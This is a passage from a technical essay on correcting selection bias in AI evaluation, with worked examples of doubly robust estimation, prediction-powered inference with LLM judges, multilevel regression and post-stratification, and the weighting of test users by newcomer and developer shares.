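If the weights are correct, the first factor is zero for every unit. If the model is correct, the prediction errors average to zero among units with the same covariates. The bias is then zero for any weights computed from those covariates, provided that inclusion is unrelated to the outcome among units with the same covariates.

The derivation treats m̂ as fixed, so analysts often use cross-fitting. They fit the model on one part of the data, calculate the estimate on another, and then swap the parts.

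Suppose the company wants to estimate the new version's disclaimer rate in the first case, which is actually 56%. Its outcome model is right about developers but may predict 70% for newcomers instead of the correct 90%.

| Prediction for newcomers | Weights for newcomers and developers | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (right) | 1 and 1 (wrong) | 56% | 0 | 56% |
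| 70% (wrong) | 3 and 0.5 (right) | 44% | 12 points | 56% |
| 70% (wrong) | 1 and 1 (wrong) | 44% | 4 points | 48% |

Post-stratification is a special case of the doubly robust estimator. If m̂ is the sample mean of each stratum and everyone in a stratum has the same weight, the prediction errors in each stratum add up to zero, so the correction is zero. If experience is the company's only covariate, it therefore gains nothing from the doubly robust form. Combining weights with a model becomes useful with many covariates, or with the text of a conversation, because nobody can form adequate strata by hand in those cases.

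The idea of combining weights with an outcome model predates the term "double robustness". *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) traces it to survey statisticians in the 1970s, who knew the response probabilities from the survey's design and used a regression to gain precision.

To estimate an effect, the analyst applies the formula to each arm and subtracts. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) simulated a trial of about 200 people within a group of 2,000 and estimated the effect among those who had not taken part. Participation depended strongly on a covariate that changed the effect. With every model correctly specified, the standard error was 1.06 for normalised weighting, 0.39 for a doubly robust estimator with normalised weights, and 0.28 for the outcome model alone. Combining the weights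 with outcome predictions therefore removed most of the variance of weighting alone. The combined estimator was somewhat less precise than the outcome model alone, but it gives protection against a wrong model.

### Prediction-powered inference

In AI evaluation, the predictions often come from another AI system. A language model can judge thousands of replies, while people can rate only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference averages the judge's ratings over all the replies, then adds the average difference (human rating minus judge rating) on the replies that people also rated. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) identifies this estimator of a mean as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling, as does the title of *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026).

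A harsh judge does not bias the result, because the human ratings reveal the harshness. If people rate n replies chosen at random from the N that the judge rates, the variance is approximately:

σ²/N + (1 − R²) × σ² × (1/n − 1/N)

σ² is the variance of human ratings and R² is the share of it that the judge's ratings explain. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example with an R² of 0.70. The evaluator can reach the target precision with 65 human reviews and 2,000 judge ratings, or with 100 human reviews and 400 judge ratings. By the formula, either combination is worth about 200 human reviews without a judge.

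The basic method assumes that the replies people rate are a random sample of the target. It corrects for the judge's errors but not for an unrepresentative sample, so it is the doubly robust estimator with every weight set to 1. In the running example, it would give the 48% in the last row of the table. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a version with survey weights, for cases where the people who answered form a probability sample.

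### Persona ratings and unrepresentative raters

Evaluators of AI systems rarely have such a sample. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, addresses this for a test in which the raters and the rated replies both differ from those in deployment, and some raters drop out. Each rating's weight is the frequency of its combination of rater and content in deployment, divided by the frequency of that combination in the test and by the chance that such a rater completes the rating.

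Their outcome model uses the rater's characteristics, the content, and a persona rating, the score a language model gives when told to rate the content as someone with those characteristics would. Because the persona rating is only a covariate, the outcome model can learn to give it little influence if it tracks human ratings badly, and improves if it tracks them well.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on synthetic data and on two partly simulated data sets:

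- **PRISM.** They sampled 1,000 real conversations. The test conversations were on controversial topics, and the target conversations had no set topic. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings of helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 100.
- **DICES.** They used 300 conversations, with 25 real human ratings of harmfulness each, on a scale from 1 to 4. The test conversations each contained one type of harm, and the target conversations several.

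In both, they shifted the mix of raters from the DICES mix towards US census figures and removed some ratings to imitate dropout. They made most of the persona ratings by adding controlled error to the ratings they treated as human. The table averages over different amounts of shift, dropout and persona quality. PPI++ and RePPI refine prediction-powered inference. RePPI recalibrates the predictions and comes from *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025).

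| Method | PRISM, average error | PRISM, coverage | DICES, average error | DICES, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, two-step weights | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, direct weights | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

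The best doubly robust version has the smallest error on both data sets, although its nominal 95% intervals still contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Performance depends heavily on how the analyst estimates the weights. The two-step version fits one model for the shift and another for dropout, then divides by the completion probability, which magnifies errors where that probability is small. On DICES, its coverage is below RePPI's. The direct version estimates the whole ratio at once, using a "Riesz loss".

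The comparison probably understates how well weighting alone can perform. The weighting estimate divides by the number of sampled units, as Horvitz-Thompson does, rather than by the sum of their weights, as Hájek does. Its error is 25 points, against 1.3 for unweighted ratings, which suggests that the estimated weights did not average to one. A Hájek version would probably have done better. The PRISM results also show only that the method can recover GPT-5's ratings, whereas DICES provides a test against human ratings.

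The theory guarantees the confidence intervals only if both the weights and the outcome model converge on the truth and the product of their errors shrinks faster than one over the square root of the sample size. Two moderately good models can meet this condition, since it is enough for each error to shrink slightly faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. If one model stays wrong however much data is collected, the estimate may still be consistent, but the theory no longer guarantees its interval.

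The method also assumes no concept drift, meaning that for the same recorded rater characteristics and content, the distribution of ratings is the same in the test and in deployment. For example, 60-year-old nurses in a paid study must, on average, rate a given reply the same way as similar nurses who use the product. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) makes a similar assumption for its own doubly robust method. Guerdan and colleagues leave the consequences of concept drift to future work.

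### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Another way to combine population shares with an outcome model is designed for the small strata, or cells, that come from crossing many covariates. Some of these cells may have no testers. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) explains that analysts who use plain post-stratification usually handle such cells by merging them or by ignoring interactions between covariates.

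Multilevel regression with post-stratification estimates the cells together. The analyst fits a regression in which each cell has its own mean and the means share a common distribution, then averages the fitted means, weighting each by its cell's population count. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) places the result between "no pooling", where each group stands alone, and "full pooling", where all groups have the same mean, at a point determined by the data.

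Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, gives an approximate formula for the simplest version:

estimate for cell j = (ȳⱼ + δⱼȳ) / (1 + δⱼ), where δⱼ = σⱼ² / (nⱼσ_θ²)

ȳⱼ is the cell's sample mean, ȳ is the unweighted mean of the whole sample, σⱼ² is the variance within the cell, and σ_θ² is the variance between cell means. Suppose three of four testers in a cell of newcomers get a disclaimer, the sample mean is 22%, and the variances are 0.16 and 0.04. Then δⱼ is 1, and the estimate is halfway between 75% and 22%, or 48.5%. With 40 testers and the same rate, δⱼ is 0.1 and the estimate is about 70%.

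In this example, pooling towards the sample mean also brings back part of the selection bias, because the test has too many developers, which lowers the mean. Si shows that pooling this way is biased even when plain post-stratification is not, though it is less biased than the unweighted mean. Adding good predictors to the regression remedies this, because each cell's estimate then moves towards its predicted value instead. If the regression includes experience and predicts 90% for these newcomers, the four-tester cell gets an estimate of 82.5%.

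The method is common in election forecasting. Si cites its use to estimate US voting behaviour in 2012 from an unrepresentative poll of 350,000 Xbox users. Critics point out that its accuracy varies substantially between applications. In response, Si estimates each unit's inclusion probability and adds flexible functions of it to the regression as predictors, so that the outcome model uses the information in the weights. In Si's simulations, this improves on other methods mainly in estimates for small subgroups. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a more recent review, covers both the standard method and this extension, and notes that all such methods reduce selection error by specifying an outcome model, so their success still depends on that model.

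### HUMAINE

HUMAINE, the comparison of 28 AI models described earlier, applies this approach. Petrova and colleagues recruited its participants through Prolific, a platform for paid research, and collected 119,890 judgements. They grouped participants by age, ethnic group and political affiliation in the US and the UK into 22 overlapping strata of similar size. Each participant chose a topic, exchanged at least three turns with a pair of models, and judged them on four specific qualities and overall.

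The analysis converts these judgements into skill scores. For a participant comparing models A and B, the advantage of A is:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

θ is a model's general skill, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age, ethnic and political groups. The probabilities that A wins, that the two tie and that B wins are proportional to e^η, ν and e^−η, where ν measures how readily people declare a tie. The regression pools the adjustments towards zero by an amount it estimates from the data, so a group needs consistent evidence to move far from the general ranking.

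To represent the population, Petrova and colleagues average each model's adjustments one axis at a time, weighting by census shares, and add the results to the model's general skill. They need only the share of each age group, each ethnic group and so on, not of every combination, because they assume that the three adjustments add up.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Its rank rose with participants' age, and it came first in the older groups of both countries. Older participants also found it harder to choose, declaring overall ties in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% among those aged 18 to 34. Ties were far more common on trust, ethics and safety, at 65%, so open-ended conversations provide little evidence of how people compare models on those qualities.

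The additive assumption fits some of these groups better than others. When Petrova and colleagues checked it on tie rates, combinations of age and politics in the US explained only 7% of the variation beyond their separate effects, but combinations of politics and ethnicity explained 41% in the US and 50% in the UK. Some of the UK figure is probably noise, since one combination had only 26 observations. They left interactions out because a three-way combination typically had about 105 observations, which they considered too few to avoid overfitting. Partial pooling makes small cells usable, though it can't add information missing from the sample.

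A subtler problem is that the leaderboard averages skills before converting them into win probabilities, which is not the same as averaging the groups' win probabilities. Suppose two groups of equal size never declare ties, and A's advantage is 1 in one group and −0.2 in the other. A wins 88% of comparisons in the first group and 40% in the second, an average of 64%, but the average advantage of 0.4 converts to 69%. The discrepancy is small when the groups differ little. An analyst who wants the population's actual win rate should convert first and then average.

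Census weights are suitable for estimating the public's preferences. A company whose users are younger than the public would instead need the share of its own users in each group, and it could apply those shares to the same fitted model without collecting new votes.

### Sparse user feedback

Companies can also collect data more cheaply from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their products than from paid raters. Few people press these buttons, and dissatisfied people press them more often than satisfied ones. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) proposes a hierarchical Bayesian correction. It groups conversations into topics, estimates the quality of replies in each topic with partial pooling, and averages the estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all traffic.

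Topic shares alone cannot solve the problem, because the outcome affects who responds. Suppose a topic has 1,000 conversations, 40 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. These counts would result if 80% of the replies were good, and 5% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users responded. They would also result if 40% of the replies were good and 10% of each group responded. More feedback of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right, because the company observes two numbers per topic and has three unknowns: the share of good replies and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

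Morandi and Viswanathan add prior assumptions about how people use the buttons. They assume that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users respond about 2.5 times as often, with a wide margin around each figure. They make no such assumption about the quality of the replies.

The method was tested on UltraFeedback, a public data set with four model replies to each prompt and a GPT-4 score for each reply. The test used 20,000 replies to 5,000 prompts. Replies that scored at least 7 out of 10 counted as good, and 62.5% did. The scores were then hidden and feedback was simulated, with dissatisfied users responding up to ten times as often as satisfied ones, depending on the topic.

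| Method | Estimated share of good replies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the feedback | 26% | – |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 38% | – |
| Hierarchical, equal response rates within a topic | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Hierarchical, unequal rates, weak priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Hierarchical, unequal rates, informed priors | 55% | 38% to 72% |

Weighting by each topic's response rate is arithmetically the same as post-stratifying by topic, so both classical methods give the same estimate, which is much less accurate than the informed model's. When Morandi and Viswanathan varied the maximum response ratio from 1 to 30, the informed model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points, while the plain average's error rose from 2.5 to 43.

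However, the test favours the informed model, because its prior is centred on 7%, exactly the average response rate of satisfied users in the simulation, where the rate varies evenly between 2% and 12%. With no difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the priors were wrong, and the informed model was off by 12.5 points, compared with 0.2 for simple topic weighting. The study also discards the 49% of replies that the clustering software could not assign to a topic. A company that did the same would be estimating quality for only half its traffic and would probably leave out its unusual requests.

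### Wrong models and narrow intervals

An outcome model can produce a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated their simulation 50 times. The hierarchical model that assumes equal response rates within a topic had a typical interval less than 6 points wide but a typical error of 26 points, and its intervals never contained the true value. Partial pooling reduces the variance whether or not its assumptions are true. The usual checks would not have exposed the problem, because the model predicted the observed feedback almost as well as the informed model did.

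Adding weights to an outcome model does not always help. Kang and Schafer built an example in which an analyst's outcome and response models are both slightly wrong. Each model's predictions correlate at about 0.9 with those from the correct model, and in a sample the outcome regression explains 81% of the variance with no obvious warning signs. In samples of 1,000, the standard doubly robust estimate is nearly unbiased if either model is correct. With both wrong, it averages 21 points below the true mean of 210, and its root mean squared error is 157, because a few respondents occasionally receive enormous weights. None of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than simple regression predictions from the same wrong outcome model.

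The bias formula shows how this can happen. In the running example, predictions alone gave 44% when the truth was 56%. If the company also gave newcomers a weight of 9 instead of 3, the correction would be 36 points and the estimate would be 80%, twice as far from the truth as the 44% estimate.

Defenders of the combined approach can reply that this is mostly an argument against extreme weights. Kang and Schafer describe their result as one artificial example, and other doubly robust forms did much better in the same example. Weighting the regression itself cut the error from 157 to 3.3. Sorting units into five classes by estimated response probability, and adding the classes to the regression as predictors, cut it to 2.1. Si recommends a similar approach for multilevel regression.

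Including the uncertainty about selection in the model can correct intervals that are too narrow. The informed model's intervals contained the truth in all 50 of the repeated simulations, but they were typically 40 points wide, and its central estimate was too low in 45 of them. Intervals this wide reflect the uncertainty about selection, but a company could not use them to detect a change of a few points between versions.

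Analysts can also compare methods that depend on different assumptions. Dahabreh and colleagues did this with a trial of heart surgery, using 731 patients who had agreed to randomisation to estimate the effect among 955 who had not. Weighting, outcome modelling and three doubly robust estimators gave similar results, which suggests that the results did not depend on the choice of model. But comparing methods, like comparing weighted and unweighted estimates, cannot reveal an error that all the estimates share.

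A small set of independent labels is a stronger check, and Morandi and Viswanathan recommend one where available. If a company drew 100 replies at random from all its traffic and had people judge them, the standard error would be about 5 points. That is too imprecise to replace the model, but precise enough to reveal a 26-point error in an estimate with a 6-point interval.

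## Whether the two methods differ when weights are estimated

Miratrix and colleagues' variance formula for the double-Hájek estimator assumes that the analyst knows every weight. A company that recruits testers through developer channels does not set their inclusion probabilities, so it has to estimate the weights, usually by comparing its testers with its user records. When the covariates are categories, such as newcomer and developer, weighting with these estimates is the same calculation as post-stratification.

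### One estimate by two routes

It is again easiest to start with a single rate. Let fₖ be the population share of stratum k, nₖ the number of sampled units in it, and n the size of the whole sample. The estimated weight of each unit in the stratum is the population share divided by the realised sample share:

ŵₖ = fₖ / (nₖ/n)

The units in stratum k have a combined weight of nₖŵₖ = nfₖ, so the weights of the whole sample add up to exactly n. The weighted mean is:

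(1/n) × sum over strata of ŵₖ × (total outcome in stratum k) = sum over strata of fₖȳₖ

Here ȳₖ is the mean outcome in stratum k, and the right-hand side is the post-stratified mean. Because the weights add up to n, the Horvitz-Thompson and Hájek estimators are also equal.

In the earlier sample of 220 newcomers and 800 developers, the true weights of 3 for newcomers and 0.5 for developers gave a disclaimer rate of 61.4% with Horvitz-Thompson and 57.9% with Hájek. The estimated weights are 0.6/(220/1,020) = 2.78 for newcomers and 0.4/(800/1,020) = 0.51 for developers. With 198 disclaimers among newcomers and 40 among developers, the weighted rate is (198 × 2.78 + 40 × 0.51)/1,020, or 56%. Post-stratification gives the same rate, since 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%.

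### The treated fraction

For a treatment effect, the analyst must also estimate the fraction of each stratum that received the treatment. The company assigned each version with probability one half, but suppose that, as before, 110 newcomers and 390 developers received the new version. The other 90 newcomers and 410 developers received the old one. The sample has exactly the expected 200 newcomers and 800 developers, so the estimated sampling weights equal the true ones, 3 for newcomers and 0.5 for developers.

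An analyst who uses the assigned probability of one half divides each arm's total by 100 for newcomers and by 400 for developers. The estimated effect is (99 − 72)/100, or 27 points, for newcomers and (19.5 − 20.5)/400, or −0.25 points, for developers. Averaging these by population share gives 16.1 points, compared with a true effect of 6 and a double-Hájek estimate of 10.8 for the same split.

If we replace the assignment probability of one half with the fractions actually assigned to the new version, 110/200 for newcomers and 390/800 for developers, we divide each total by the actual number of people who contributed to it. The effect is then 99/110 − 72/90 = 10 points for newcomers and 0 for developers, so the population effect is 6 points, as with post-stratification. Estimating the sampling weights separately in each arm gives the same result. Newcomers make up 22% of the new-version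 arm and 18% of the old-version arm, so their weights are 0.6/0.22 = 2.73 in the new-version arm and 0.6/0.18 = 3.33 in the old-version arm.

### What the company knows

With categorical covariates, the methods part over which quantities the company knows.

| What the company knows | Weighting | Post-stratification |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | Estimates the weights from the shares | Gives the same estimate |
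| Inclusion probabilities set by design | Uses them directly | Estimates the shares from them |
| Neither, but it has a random sample of its users | Estimates the shares, then the weights | Gives the same estimate |

In the second row, the two methods still give the same estimate of a single rate if everyone in a stratum has the same weight. But their estimates of an effect can differ, because only post-stratification corrects the mix of strata in each arm.

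Unlike estimated weights, design probabilities account for every difference in the chance of selection, whether or not anyone recorded the reason. If newcomers who use the AI heavily volunteer more often than other newcomers, weights estimated from experience alone will still be the same for all newcomers. A company that knows both the design probabilities and each stratum's share of the target population can use the probabilities within strata and the shares across them. A company can't use either method without information about its target population.

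### Why estimated weights can beat true ones

Weighting by an estimated probability is often more precise than weighting by the true one, as Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003) proved in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*. The propensity score is a unit's probability of treatment given its covariates. Weighting by a sufficiently flexible estimate of it achieves the lowest large-sample variance possible without assuming a particular form for the outcomes, while weighting by the true score generally leaves a higher variance.

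Their introductory example is about sampling. An analyst has a random list of N units and knows a two-valued covariate for all of them, but sees the outcome for only about half, each chosen with probability one half. The large-sample variances are:

True weights: (1/N) × (2A + B + C)

Estimated weights: (1/N) × (2A + B)

A is the average variance within strata, B is the variance between stratum means, and C is the average squared stratum mean. In the first case, with a list of 1,000 users, the standard error of the new version's disclaimer rate is 2.8 percentage points with true weights and 1.8 with estimated weights.

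The extra term, C, depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. Counting replies without a disclaimer, instead of replies with one, lowers the standard error with true weights from 2.8 to 2.6 points, although the data contain the same information. *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation* (Herren and Hahn, 2023) calls the estimator with true weights "perverse" because its variance grows without limit as the outcomes move away from zero.

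An addendum by Hirano and colleagues (2002) shows that, in large samples, estimating the weights is equivalent to using the true weights and then subtracting a correction for each stratum. The correction is the surplus of sampled units times their weight and expected outcome. In the sample with 220 newcomers, the surplus is 20 people with a weight of 3 and a disclaimer rate of 90%. The correction is therefore 20 × 3 × 0.9/1,000, or 5.4 points, which lowers the Horvitz-Thompson estimate from 61.4% to 56%. Estimating the weights makes this correction without the explicit outcome model that the doubly robust estimator uses.

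The next table shows where the gain comes from in the first case, with 1,000 testers. For the single rate, all 1,000 use the new version.

| What the analyst estimates | Standard error, effect | Standard error, single rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Total weights only (Hájek) | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Sample share of each stratum | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Sample share and treated fraction of each stratum | 3.1 | – |

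For the treatment effect, almost all the gain from using estimated weights instead of true ones comes from estimating the treated fraction. Much of that gain also disappears if the analyst normalises the true weights, as in the Hájek estimator.

Herren and Hahn derive the comparison for finite samples and find exceptions. When average outcomes are close to zero, estimating the weights corrects little, and the true weights can give a more precise result. For a rare behaviour, such as a disclaimer that appears in 1% of replies in every stratum, estimating the weights reduces the variance of the estimated rate by only about 1%.

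They also find the true propensity score useful when there are too many strata, because the analyst can merge strata with the same true score without introducing bias. Merging lowers the variance if the strata's outcomes have the same means and variances, but it can also discard a useful predictor. The company gives every tester the same chance of getting the new version, so this approach would merge newcomers with developers and lose the precision gained by comparing testers within each group.

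The advantage of estimating weights extends only partly to sampling. Estimating the sample's make-up helps, because the analyst needs to correct for the people who actually entered. But error increases if the target population's make-up is also estimated, because the true population shares are part of the quantity the analyst wants.

### The toy trial and the two sample sizes

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024) analyse both kinds of estimation in *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*. They combine a randomised controlled trial (RCT) of n people with a separate random sample of m people from the target population, for whom the analyst knows the covariates but not the outcomes. They assume that each stratum has the same average effect in the trial as in the target population.

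In their toy trial of 150 people, the treatment works better for carriers of a genetic mutation. Carriers make up 75% of the trial population but 30% of the target population, so the trial overstates the effect in the target population. The analyst estimates the target shares from 1,000 people. On average, the weights are about 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 for carriers and 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 for everyone else. Over 1,000 simulated repetitions, the weighted estimates centred on the target effect, and estimating the treated fraction made them clearly less variable.

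Weighting reduces precision even in this simple trial. If outcomes are equally variable in both groups, the weighted estimate from the 150 participants is about as precise as an estimate from 72 people recruited in the target's proportions.

Estimated weights can introduce a small bias, because the trial may contain nobody from some stratum. When the analyst uses the assigned treatment probability, Colnet and colleagues prove that:

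|bias| ≤ (1 − smallest stratum's share of the trial population)ⁿ × average size of the stratum effects in the target population

The first factor is the chance that the trial misses its rarest stratum. In the toy trial, that chance is 0.75¹⁵⁰, which is practically zero. But a test of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing a stratum that supplies one recruit in 1,000. Estimating the treated fraction makes this worse, because each arm must then include someone from the stratum, and a given arm has a 61% chance of including nobody from it.

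When both samples are large, the variance of the fully estimated version is approximately:

(1/n) × sum over strata of (fₖ²/sₖ) × [S₁ₖ²/p + S₀ₖ²/(1 − p)] + (1/m) × (variance of the stratum effects across the target population)

Here sₖ is the stratum's share of the trial population, p is the probability of treatment, and S₁ₖ² and S₀ₖ² are the outcome variances within the stratum. The first term is the variance of the post-stratified estimate when the target population's shares are known. The second is the variance added by estimating those shares. Once the second term makes up most of the total, recruiting more people for the trial hardly improves the estimate, as Colnet and colleagues confirm in simulations with a small target sample. They suggest using the formula to decide which sample to enlarge.

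A small target sample is enough to estimate the company's effect. The effects of 10 points and 0 have a variance of 24 squared points across users, so checking the experience of only 100 randomly chosen users adds about 0.2 squared points to a variance of 9.4, and the standard error stays at 3.1 points. Estimating a single rate takes a much larger sample, because the disclaimer rates of newcomers and developers differ by 85 points. The standard error of a single rate is 1.3 points with known shares, 1.9 with shares estimated from 1,000 users, and 4.4 with shares estimated from 100 users.

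Reweighting does not always make an estimate noisier than the original trial's. The formula gives a smaller variance when the trial over-represents people whose outcomes are unusually variable. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with covariates from CRASH-3, a trial of a drug for traumatic brain injury, and Traumabase, a French register of trauma patients. They simulated outcomes that were noisier for patients treated late, who were more common in the trial than in the target population. The weighted and unweighted estimates had similar variances.

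### Choosing covariates

An analyst who estimates weights must choose which covariates to include. Colnet and colleagues' rule depends on whether a covariate is an effect modifier and whether it is shifted, meaning that its distribution differs between the test and the target population. The formulas below assume that the new covariate is independent of those already in use. Let gᵥ be the share of the population with value v of the new covariate, and hᵥ the share of the test with that value.

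**Shifted effect modifiers are necessary.** Omitting one leaves a bias of:

sum over values of (hᵥ − gᵥ) × (effect at value v)

For experience, this is the −4 points calculated earlier.

**Unshifted effect modifiers improve precision.** Weighting does not need them to remove bias, but Colnet and colleagues prove that adding one cannot raise the large-sample variance. When half of each stratum gets each version, the post-stratified variance formula puts the saving at:

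(2/n) × sum over strata of fₖwₖ × (B₁ₖ² + B₀ₖ²)

B₁ₖ² and B₀ₖ² are the variances of the mean outcome under each version across values of the new covariate within stratum k. An unshifted covariate that predicts outcomes equally well under both versions therefore also helps, even though it does not modify the effect.

**Shifted covariates unrelated to the outcome inflate the variance.** Adding one multiplies the large-sample variance by:

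sum over values of gᵥ²/hᵥ

This multiplier is 1 if the covariate is not shifted and greater than 1 if it is.

The table applies the rule to four covariates that a company might hold. The links between these covariates and disclaimers are assumptions for illustration. Each row after the first adds one covariate to an analysis that already uses account age, which separates newcomers from developers in this example.

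| Covariate | Share of test | Share of population | Link with disclaimers | Result of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age: new accounts | 20% | 60% | Changes the effect | Removes a 4-point bias |
| Task type: requests for advice | 50% | 50% | Changes outcomes and the effect | Standard error falls from 3.1 to 2.7 |
| Device: phone | 20% | 60% | None | Standard error rises from 3.1 to 4.3 |
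| Language: not English | 20% | 40% | Unknown | Depends on whether it changes the effect |

For task type, the calculation assumes that newcomers who ask for advice always receive a disclaimer, and that the disclaimer rate for their other requests rises from 60% to 80%. Among developers, the rate is 10% for advice and 0 for everything else. Task type must describe the user's request, which the new version cannot have changed, not the conversation that followed. Device shifts as much as account age, and its multiplier is 0.6²/0.2 + 0.4²/0.8 = 2, so including it is like discarding half the testers.

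The rule is hard to apply to language, for example, because the company can see that language is shifted, but a test of 1,000 people gives little evidence about whether the effect differs between languages. If the effect does not differ, and language is unrelated to disclaimers, including language raises the standard error from 3.1 to 3.4 points. If the effects differ by 10 points, omitting language leaves a 2-point bias. With 1,000 testers, including language reduces the total error only if the difference exceeds about 8 points. With 10,000 testers, the threshold is about 2.4 points, so a larger test justifies including more doubtful covariates.

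A shifted covariate may also predict the outcome without modifying the effect. In the CRASH-3 simulation, the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, influenced outcomes but not the treatment's effect, and adding it to the weights increased the variance. Suppose, similarly, that the new version raised the disclaimer rate by 10 points for both developers and newcomers. Leaving experience out would give a standard error of 2.7 points, and weighting by its population shares would give 3.1. Post-stratifying by experience with the sample's own shares would give the lowest standard error, 1.9, but it is safe only if the company is confident that the effect is the same in both groups.

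A covariate's importance for estimating a single rate depends on whether it predicts the outcome. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, explain that weighting for non-response reduces bias only if the covariate is related to both response and outcome, and that a covariate related to the outcome can also reduce variance. In their 2004 working paper, they conclude that predicting the outcome matters most and predicting response is secondary. Adjusting for experience would then be necessary to estimate the company's disclaimer rate, even if the effect were the same in both groups.

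Colnet and colleagues observe that practitioners usually include almost every available covariate for fear of missing an important one. They recommend that people who know the subject choose a limited number instead, which also keeps the strata from becoming too small.

### Strata of estimated inclusion probability

Education researchers often know too many characteristics of each school to form strata from all of them, because they can run an experiment in only a few dozen schools. *Generalizing from unrepresentative experiments* (O'Muircheartaigh and Hedges, 2014) and *Improving Generalizations From Experiments Using Propensity Score Subclassification* (Tipton, 2013) combine the characteristics into one score, the estimated probability that a unit with those characteristics is in the study. The analyst then post-stratifies by ranges of this score.

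Hedges (2013) reports in *Recommendations for Practice* that five to seven strata remove at least 90% of the bias due to variation in the score. With five strata of equal population size, the estimate is the simple average of the five effects. The remaining bias can still matter for a single rate. If the company measured experience on a continuous scale and the biases were the same as before, removing 90% would leave 0.4 points of bias in the effect but 3.4 points in the new version's disclaimer rate.

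Hedges describes applying the method to the Tennessee class size experiment, which reduced classes from an average of 22 pupils to 15 in 79 schools. Using ten covariates, he and O'Muircheartaigh estimated the effect for all children in Tennessee. The result differed from the conventional estimate by less than 1%, and its standard error was about 15% larger. For Los Angeles, the estimated effect was half as large and the standard error six times as large. Because that standard error was twice the estimate, the experiment provided almost no information about the effect in Los Angeles, though it supported a conclusion about Tennessee.

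A wider spread of sites does not guarantee that results will generalise. Three experiments with mathematics software covered 90 middle schools across Texas, and the researchers had 26 covariates for the state's 1,713 eligible schools. They could estimate effects for particular districts, but still could not generalise to the whole state with any confidence. When a stratum has no units in one arm, Hedges says researchers can either narrow the target population or use an assumption to fill in the missing effect. He adds that they usually do neither and apply the conventional estimate to everyone.

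*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) criticises the method for assuming that the effect within each stratum is the same in the study and in the target population, which is rarely true. People can have similar scores for different reasons. A newcomer who writes in English and a developer who writes in Polish might be equally likely to join the company's test but respond differently to the new version.

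The score also conflicts with the rule for choosing covariates, because it reflects whatever distinguishes testers from other users. Device would influence it heavily, although device is unrelated to disclaimers. Task type would have no influence because it is distributed the same way in both groups, even though adjusting for it would improve precision. Analysts can reduce these problems by leaving irrelevant covariates out of the score and adjusting for good predictors of the outcome within strata of the score.

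Tipton (2014), in *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, recommends forming strata before recruitment, using covariates that might explain differences in effects, and then recruiting from every stratum. When she applied this to a completed education experiment, the selected sample matched the population better on most covariates and left fewer parts of it unrepresented, even with high non-response. The company could also group its users by account age and language before inviting anyone, to find out which groups are hard to recruit while it can still look for more users in those groups.

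## Whether the variance results hold when the units are prompts

The results on weighting and post-stratification come from experiments that reveal only one of each unit's two outcomes. A paired run reveals both, which changes several of those results.

Suppose the company recruits 1,000 people as before, takes the first request from each, and sends it to both versions. The units are now prompts, but each person supplies only one, so newcomers still write 60% of the prompts in the target population and about 20% of those in the test, and the weights are still 3 and 0.5.

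### What a paired run removes

A paired run has no arms, so it removes the error from assignment and leaves only the error from sampling. The estimate is the weighted mean of the individual differences:

paired estimate = (sum of wᵢΔᵢ over the sample) / (sum of wᵢ over the sample)

Miratrix and colleagues call this an "oracle" estimator, because researchers running a survey experiment never see both outcomes for the same respondent. In their Simulation A, its standard error was 1.84, compared with 3.91 for the double-Hájek estimator, so treatment assignment caused more than three quarters of the double-Hájek estimator's variance.

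For the company, assume that each version always gives the same reply to a given prompt, and that every prompt with a disclaimer under the old version keeps it under the new. The difference is then 1 for 10% of newcomers' prompts and 0 for all other prompts. The Hájek variance formula applies, with the difference in place of the outcome:

Variance ≈ (1/E[n]) × population average of wᵢ(Δᵢ − τ)²

Here τ is the population effect, 6 points.

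- Among newcomers' prompts, the average squared deviation from 0.06 is 0.1 × 0.94² + 0.9 × 0.06² = 0.0916. They contribute 0.6 × 3 × 0.0916 = 0.1649.
- Among developers' prompts, it is 0.06² = 0.0036. They contribute 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.0036 = 0.0007.
- The variance is 0.1656/1,000, so the standard error is 1.29 points.

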